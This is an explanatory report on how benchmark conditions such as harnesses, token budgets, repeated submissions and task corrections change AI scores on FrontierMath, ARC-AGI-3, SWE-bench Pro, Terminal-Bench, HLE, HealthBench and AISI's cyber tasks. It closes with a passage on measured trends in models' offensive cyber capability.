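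The corrections could have had a large effect on Tier 4 scores because the tier has so few problems. Before them, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems, or 38%. Epoch AI removed seven, leaving 41. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven, its score would rise to 44% with no new solutions. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems after failing the faulty versions, it would reach 73%. The true effect was probably much smaller, but comparing an old Tier 4 score with a new one could overstate progress by up to 35 points.

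Epoch AI's scores for the corrected Tier 4 avoid this problem. GPT-5, which ranked first on Epoch AI's overall index when it came out in August 2025, scores 22%. By November 2026 the best score was 100%. Both scores are for the corrected problems, so the corrections can't explain the 78-point rise, though differences in reasoning effort or sampling may have contributed.

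## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, after leading models had become good at the grid puzzles in its first two benchmarks. ARC Prize also suspected that developers had trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the new benchmark, a collection of unfamiliar games that a model plays one move at a time. A full game can take hundreds of moves, so a model's score depends heavily on what it can remember from earlier moves.

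### The games and the scoring rule

Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. On each turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

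ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 private games for a competition. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If that number is h and the model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

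(h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the baseline can get a small bonus, which can make up for a slower level in the same game, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first level contributes about 5% of the score and the last 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

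Because the ratio is squared, scores don't rise in proportion to skill. A model that cuts its actions on a level from three times as many as a human to the same number raises its score on that level from 11% to 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow would score at most 4% on the level. But a model has to finish each level to reach the next, so one that starts slowly also loses the chance to do better on later levels.

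### A deliberately plain harness

ARC Prize's Standard harness sends the model the grid as text and gives it no tools. The model also gets a short prompt with instructions to win the game and reply with its next action, and a note that its whole reply will be available on the next turn. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general ability, and worried that scores from a more elaborate harness would partly reflect its builders' ingenuity.

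ARC Prize had tested this concern before the release by hiring researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then trying those harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one. On another game outside the three, it scored 0% both with and without a harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the harness designers had seen doesn't carry over to new ones. The 0% result supports this, but the 97.1% result suggests that a harness can sometimes help with a new game too.

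Scores in the Standard harness were very low at first. Opus 4.6 led with 0.5% when the benchmark was released, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the June 1 record at 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. ARC Prize had limited time to test the model and ran it only at high reasoning effort, so its best possible score may have been higher.

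### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

Sol's score of 7.8% surprised OpenAI because the model had completed commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its researchers found when they examined Sol's attempts.

Like other reasoning models, Sol writes private reasoning before each reply. The Standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. On the next turn, Sol had access to its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost its early observations too.

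OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the interface it recommends to software developers. First it kept Sol's private reasoning from one turn to the next. Then it used compaction, which summarized old messages instead of dropping them, to preserve what Sol had learned. The limit on the history changed from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, but these are similar lengths here because most of the history consists of grids, in which one character is about one token.

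With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

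The model and the games stayed the same, so the 25-point gain came from the harness, apart from any chance variation. The gain equals six perfect games out of 25, which is too much for luck in one or two games to explain. OpenAI reported only the combined result for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two models used different harnesses and also played different games, with Sol tested on the public games and Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games could change a score by several points.

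ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or semi-private games are harder. In its April 2026 paper, it describes the public games as materially easier. In the November version of its testing policy, it describes them as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private games. Sol's two scores fit the paper's account better.

François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that comparisons become less equal when developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder suggested that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, part of Opus 5's 22-point lead over Sol on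 the semi-private games may also have come from the test conditions.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's private reasoning between turns and used compaction, both OpenAI features for managing long histories.

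| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

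Astra's best score in the Provider Adapter was 37.2 points higher than its best in the Standard harness, and the run cost 28% less. At equal reasoning effort, the adapter raised its score by between 36 points (at max) and 80 points (at low). Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but hardly changed them in the adapter, where the six scores were within 3.2 points of one another.

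ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. With 55 games, failing one completely lowers the score by 1.8 points, so the order of the six adapter scores means little. But the gap between the harnesses is equivalent to about 20 complete games.

Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, it might do that thinking privately instead and then lose it.

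The scores at no effort are also a clue to which feature of the adapter helped. If that setting switches off private reasoning completely, the adapter had none to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would have to come from compaction or another difference in how the two harnesses handle the history.

Higher effort usually cost less, the reverse of the normal pattern. This is probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns, and each turn costs money because the model rereads the history. Across the public and semi-private games, ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. In those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

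Even the cheaper of the two best runs cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Its testing policy also limits a run to $10,000, and all 12 of Astra's runs cost more than that. Opus 4.8's run in June cost about $10,000, so that model may have been near the limit. If so, Astra also had a larger budget than some of the models tested earlier.

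In the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected models to solve games wastefully before learning to solve them efficiently. The points Astra missed in the Standard harness may therefore come mostly from levels it never finished.

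### Splitting the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra at 99.9%, next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's Responses API harness with two changed settings. The other two scores came from the Standard harness.

Many readers saw the numbers without the footnote. The technology news site TNW compared 99.9% with 7.8% in its launch coverage without mentioning the harness, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

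The headline change is 92.1 points. If the model is changed first, the split is

- model part: 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points
- harness part: 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points.

By this calculation, about 60% of the rise came from the model. This assumes that ARC Prize used the same Standard harness and an adequate budget for both models. The comparison uses each model's best result, regardless of reasoning effort.

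Calculating the effect of changing the harness first would require Sol's score on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. Neither OpenAI's launch table nor ARC Prize's report on Astra includes that score. OpenAI's July experiment used nearly the same two features, but on the public games, so it allows only a rough estimate.

| Assumption about Sol on the semi-private games | Sol's score with the adapter | Harness part | Model part |
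|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises by the same ratio as on the public games | 22.5% | 14.7 points | 77.4 points |
| The score rises by the same 25 points | 32.8% | 25.0 points | 67.1 points |
| The score equals the one on the public games | 38.3% | 30.5 points | 61.6 points |

The model's share is larger in all three estimates than in the first split. The harness's share would exceed 37.2 points only if Sol scored above 45% in the adapter, and it scored below 45% on the public games. The harness probably contributed between 15 and 37 points, and the model between 55 and 77.

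The maximum score of 100% also affects the split. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so another harness could add at most 37.3 points, and the adapter added 37.2. On a benchmark with harder games, the adapter might have added more, or Astra might have led Sol by more.

Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is also smaller in the Standard harness. It falls from almost 70 points in the launch table to 32.5 points between the models' best scores, or 24.6 points when both are tested at high effort. Even the high-effort comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic define their effort levels differently.

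TNW reports that an embargoed draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% for Astra instead of 99.9%. The two figures match ARC Prize's adapter scores at max and high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher of two existing results. OpenAI says in the announcement that each listed score is the highest at any effort level. Picking the best of several single runs favours lucky runs, although here the choice added only 1.3 points.

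### Neutral interface or product settings

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it gives every model the same information through the same interface and makes each model decide for itself what to write down. It believes a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. A shared harness also prevents a developer from gaining points through engineering that others haven't done.

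OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex preserve that reasoning. A test that deletes it after each move measures the model under conditions that few users of those products encounter. The two settings give the model no information about the games, and any API customer can turn them on.

OpenAI's case is strong if the question is what Astra can do. The adapter is also closer to the human test in one respect, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous turn. Although the Standard harness is the same for every model, a model that depends on retained reasoning loses more under it than one that writes full notes.

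But OpenAI's launch table was misleading as a measure of progress between models. OpenAI could have compared Astra and Sol in the Standard harness, or tested both with the adapter. Five weeks earlier, it had published evidence that the new settings would substantially raise Sol's score.

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. It now reports both kinds of result and promises to label them. It also declined to treat Astra's 99.9% as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

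ARC Prize tried a third set-up, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

### NVIDIA's harness and Claude Opus 5

TNW also reported that NVIDIA had built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. NVIDIA made a similar claim in the subtitle of its announcement. But the 100% is for the 25 public games, while the 30.2% is ARC Prize's result on the semi-private ones.

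The harness, AVO, began as a system for improving the code that runs on NVIDIA's chips. It keeps a memory of earlier results and has a supervisor that redirects the model when it stops making progress. With AVO, Opus 5 finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting from the one ARC Prize used, and it cautions that comparing the two scores doesn't directly measure what AVO contributed.

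To isolate the harness's effect, testers would need Opus 5's score on the public games in the Standard harness, or its score on the semi-private games in AVO, with the same reasoning setting in both runs being compared. Opus 5 already did well on some public games without AVO, completing five in ARC Prize's own test that no model had beaten before.

A perfect score is also easier to get on the public games than on hidden ones, because designers can study the public games and adjust a harness to them. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. There is no sign that NVIDIA did anything similar, but its result can't show how well AVO would handle unseen games.

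Like AVO, the VISTA harness, whose design influenced NVIDIA's interface, got Opus 5 through all 183 public levels, using 7,542 actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a self-reported 100.0% for another harness, Tycho, at a cost of $2,986. These results are good evidence that Opus 5 and similar models can solve the public games with enough help from a harness, but they don't support the claim that AVO added 70 points.

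### The leaderboard in October and November 2026

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed perfect or nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 (100.00%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%), Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%). Other models that ARC Prize added in October and November scored far lower, with an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. None of the new scores fell between 6% and 97%.

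The table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a score may come from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. The scores above 97% probably come from the Provider Adapter, since Astra reached only 62.7% without it, but a newer model might have done much better in the Standard harness. If the high scores do come from the Provider Adapter and the low ones from the Standard harness, the difference in harness accounts for part of the gap of more than 90 points between them.

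Comparing Anthropic's scores across the table could be misleading. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% in November, a rise of 67.5 points in less than four months. If Fable 5.2 used the adapter and gained as much from it as Astra did, about 37 of those points came from the harness and 30 from the model. This estimate is very rough because Anthropic's features for managing history may work differently from OpenAI's, and ARC Prize tested Opus 5 at only one effort level.

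## Token budgets and repeated submissions: the UK AI Security Institute's test on seven benchmarks

In most of the cases so far, developers changed the test conditions along with the model, and readers had to estimate the effect of each from incomplete scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested the same models under different conditions. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published results for six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. They added existing data from two cyber benchmarks but left them out of most of the analysis, because those runs covered a different set of models and always included feedback.

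### How the experiment worked

The six models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All six ran at high reasoning effort in the same simple harness, so no model had an advantage from better software around it.

On three of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (86 tasks), SWE-bench Pro (100) and FrontierMath (12), the model can run programs while it works. The other two require only written answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations in which responses earn points for meeting criteria that doctors wrote. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 tasks from each of these two. Because they ran subsets and changed the usual conditions, their scores are not comparable to published ones.

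The institute changed the test conditions in three ways. It set token budgets of 5 to 30 million per attempt, compacted the history once it passed 130,000 tokens, and allowed up to 999 submissions in one attempt. After each submission, it prompted the model to refine the answer or try a different approach. A second model ended the attempt if at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

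Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it, for nearly 24,000 attempts in all. The feedback showed whether an answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the attempt.

In both conditions, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A model without feedback could therefore submit the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get credit.

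### Time and turn limits as hidden token budgets

To choose a baseline, McFadyen and colleagues looked up the limits in 61 sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47 and no turn limit in 57. Almost half did not state how many submissions the model could make.

Some leaderboards limit turns or minutes instead of tokens. To convert these limits to tokens, the researchers counted the tokens each model had used in their own attempts by the time it would have reached the limit. They averaged the counts for each model, then took the median across models. SWE-bench Pro's limit of 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens, and its limit of 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns allowed 34 times as many tokens, probably because the model processes a longer history at every turn. Scale AI had tested GPT-5 under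 both limits.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a separate time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues convert this range to 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, but the conversion holds only for their models at the speeds they measured. A model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce at most 45,000 in 15 minutes, while the same model on servers twice as fast could produce 90,000. Time spent waiting for programs to finish also counts toward the time limit.

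Models can use very different numbers of tokens in the same time. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash used an average of 2.47 million tokens per task on the benchmark in just under seven minutes, while GPT-5.5 used about 242,000 in just under eight. A shared time limit would give Gemini 3.5 Flash a token budget more than ten times as large as GPT-5.5's.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that a model's pass rate seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because servers reply more slowly when they are busy. Anthropic did not measure this effect, but it did measure the effect of the test computer's limits on memory and processing power. Removing those limits raised the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 6 points with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Small increases in the limits mainly prevented crashes,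 while larger ones also let the model use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 92.1% when testers both relaxed the time limits to four hours and repaired tasks. The first score comes from *Section 6* and the second from *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, two pages of notes on Anthropic's report about the model. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from 13.7 to 16.8 points.

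The longer limits may explain only part of these gains. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 12.1 points higher on that version than on the previous one. Eight of the 28 tasks had given the model too few resources for at least one valid solution. Buchanan, Linderman and Re tested 19 agents on both versions in *Benchmarks as Software* and found that the repairs hardly changed the agents' ranking.

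The Terminal-Bench team has since set an eight-hour limit for every task in version 4.0, and the leading models rarely reach it. Models still differ in how many tokens they use. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### Where larger budgets raised scores

The table shows the average gain in percentage points from the usual budget to the tested budget. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, log₁₀(tested budget / usual budget), because some budgets grew far more than others.

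| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.4 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8.3 | 6 |
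| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-bench Pro, where nearly doubling the largest usual budget added almost nothing. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by a factor of only 1.4. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

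The baseline of 7.3 million tokens is also too high for most Terminal-Bench tasks, because it corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. A standard test would therefore stop most long attempts much closer to one million tokens.

The gain is much larger when measured from a budget of one million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. It doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* repeated the 25% figure but left out the much smaller gains in the table. The 25% figure is relevant to a Terminal-Bench task with a short time limit, but not to a SWE-bench Pro test that already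 allows 250 turns.

FrontierMath scores rose most per tenfold increase in token budget, by an average of 11.7 points, but the estimate is imprecise. With only 12 problems, that gain equals 1.4 problems, and the variation between models (11.0 points) was almost as large. The problems were also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. Still, the result suggests that Epoch AI's limit of a million tokens can stop a model too soon.

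No model's score levelled off before the usual 64,000 tokens on HLE, whereas all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 on HealthBench. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, for instance by running code, and that it can't check medical advice this way. But McFadyen and colleagues tried only one harness, and acknowledge that a different one might have made better use of the tokens.

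### What repeated submissions added

Allowing more submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. Each gain below is the difference, in percentage points, between the success rate on the first submission and the highest cumulative success rate.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
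| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |

Feedback made by far the biggest difference on HLE, where repeated submissions with feedback roughly doubled the success rate, from about 24% to just under 50%. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't try every option. But with feedback, a model can still rule out short answers one by one, and few real users could tell it which answers are wrong.

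Feedback is more realistic for programming, where a user may have tests for the code. SWE-bench Pro was the only other benchmark on which feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success. But that feedback came from the benchmark's hidden tests, and a user reporting a bug may not have equivalent tests.

The gains from larger budgets mostly remain without feedback. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench they hardly change, while on HLE the gain falls from 15.5 points to 8.3. The gains from repeated submissions should be interpreted more cautiously, because the scores without feedback still count any correct submission, including one the model later abandoned.

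McFadyen and colleagues also scored each attempt by its first or last submission, without feedback, which is closer to normal use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-bench Pro was the exception because models that found a correct repair kept it, so the 12.7-point gain there should hold for a user who takes the last repair. On some of the other benchmarks, a small trial suggested that a second model could recover much of the loss by choosing the best submission.

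HealthBench scores rose 12.7 points when models could submit more answers without feedback, but only 0.1 points with a larger token budget. These results are compatible because most of the gain from extra submissions came from the first three answers, which are short enough to fit within the usual budget. The researchers also measured the gains differently. In the submission analysis, they counted an answer as a success if it reached the median score of 0.38 out of 1, so a slight improvement could turn a failure into a success.

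Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark on which many attempts ran out of tokens. Without feedback, 34.5% of its attempts used all 10 million tokens. On each of the other four, at least 92% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating its answer. A larger budget alone would not have helped those attempts, although a harness that prompted the model differently might have led it to new ideas.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

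A tester can also spend a fixed number of tokens on several short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that had the whole budget with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it. They counted the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
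| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 0.2 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 0.02 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

One long attempt solved more tasks than ten shorter ones when the total token budget was below the figure in the last column. On Terminal-Bench, for example, ten attempts sharing 2 million tokens would get only 200,000 each, which is often too few to finish a task. An HLE question takes far fewer tokens to answer, so ten attempts start to solve more than one long attempt at a much smaller total budget.

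Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt, even at the full 10 million tokens. Two later papers suggest that both methods have limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks the gains from one long run shrink until independent attempts do better. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that independent attempts also stop helping quickly. Ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

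The scores for ten short attempts are pass@10 scores, which can be achieved in practice only if someone can recognise the correct answer. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this check, in which another agent searches the records of all the attempts and writes a final answer. This worked better than combining only the final answers or summaries of the attempts.

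Counting any success also gives a model more chances to benefit from marking errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, marked the answers on HLE and HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues compared its HLE marks with those of two stronger models and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so marking errors can't explain the 19-point gain on that benchmark.

HealthBench's 28-point gain is less certain, because part of it may be due to luck in marking. The marker's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where 0.38 counted as success. McFadyen and colleagues argued that the errors would cancel out because the marker scored answers too high about as often as too low. That is true of an average score, but pass@10 counts the best of ten. If an answer deserves 0.25 and the errors are normally distributed, it has a 29% chance of passing a single marking and a 97% chance of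 passing at least one of ten independent markings. The real effect would be smaller because the errors clustered on certain questions, so they were not fully independent.

### Comparing one model generation with the next

Testing an old model and its successor with different token budgets or submission rules can create an apparent jump in performance. If a tester gave the old model a million tokens per FrontierMath problem and its successor 10 million, the larger budget alone would add about 12 points on average to the successor's score. On HLE, giving only the new model repeated submissions and feedback could add 25 points.

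On SWE-bench Pro, all six models, including GPT-5, solved 71 of the 100 tasks in at least two attempts each. GPT-5 had scored 23.3% in Scale AI's first test, which used tight limits and medium reasoning effort. The two results are not directly comparable, because AISI used the first 100 tasks on the list, which may be easier than average, and gave feedback in half the attempts. But they suggest that GPT-5 could already solve many of the tasks it had failed.

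Under AISI's shared conditions, the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that a model could solve at least twice rose by only 3.5 points from the oldest model to the newest, according to the fitted trend. The share rose by 25 points on Terminal-Bench and 63 on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure depends on 12 problems. Newer models were also about 10 points more reliable on the SWE-bench Pro tasks they could solve.

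Testing both models with the same small budget can also understate progress. Suppose an old model scores 30% with a small budget and 32% with a large one, while its successor scores 35% and 50%. The gain is 5 points with the small budget and 18 with the large one. On FrontierMath, the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of the later models generally kept rising. AISI found a similar effect in its cyber tests.

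Among the five non-cyber benchmarks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the other three showed little or no such trend. Even on those two, Kendall's rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.6. With only six models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

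A small budget can also exaggerate progress, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same work. On tasks that all six models could solve, the fitted trend from oldest to newest shows output token use falling by about 39% on Terminal-Bench and 22% on SWE-bench Pro. A tight limit could therefore stop an older model before it finishes a task that a newer one completes. The newer model's lead could then disappear with a larger budget, as GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 did when Scale AI relaxed its limits.

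McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model generation over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. This is expensive, so AISI is trying to predict scores at large budgets from cheaper runs. It is also looking for each test's minimum informative budget, beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model solve new tasks.

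## Cyber attack tests: how the token budget changes the measured trend

AISI also measures how well models can attack computer systems, partly to help governments judge how soon they need stronger defences. It has published a doubling time for this ability, based on tests that gave every model the same token budget. Using the same budget avoids mixing old and new test conditions, but the doubling time still depends on which budget AISI chose.

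### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. The first is a suite of short tasks in which a model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model passes only if it retrieves the text, so marking needs no judgement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate of how long a human expert would need for each task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

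The short tasks each test one skill, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and takes seven. AISI reports how many steps a model completes on average and how often it reaches the end. These two ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert, so both are easier to attack than a well-defended network.

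AISI calculates time horizons only from the short tasks, because two ranges are too few to fit a curve.

### The trend at 2.5 million tokens

For its published trend, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The first rate would make the horizon 2.8 times as long after a year, and the second 5.9 times. Larger token budgets don't explain the faster trend, because AISI keeps the budget fixed to compare results over time. The 4.7-month estimate rests on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

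Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time when AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails the longest tasks, the data can't show at what length its success rate would fall to 80%, so the upper limits on both horizons are very uncertain.

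AISI kept the limit partly because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The limit produces enough failures to fit a curve, but some of those failures happen only because the model ran out of tokens. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple harness both lead it to underestimate what the models can do.

As on the software benchmarks, a tight limit favours models that need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved AISI's cyber tasks with significantly fewer output tokens, so some of the measured growth probably comes from lower token use rather than an ability to solve harder tasks.

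Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a pace similar to AISI's with a similar token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours. That horizon isn't comparable with AISI's 80% figures, but the similar doubling times suggest that AISI's trend isn't specific to its own tasks. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

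### The same tasks with 50 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models on 71 of the short tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens and five attempts per task. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tested tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

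Extra tokens help most on long tasks. AISI looked up the cheapest successful run by any model for each of 78 cyber tasks and compared its token use with the time a human expert would need. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a,

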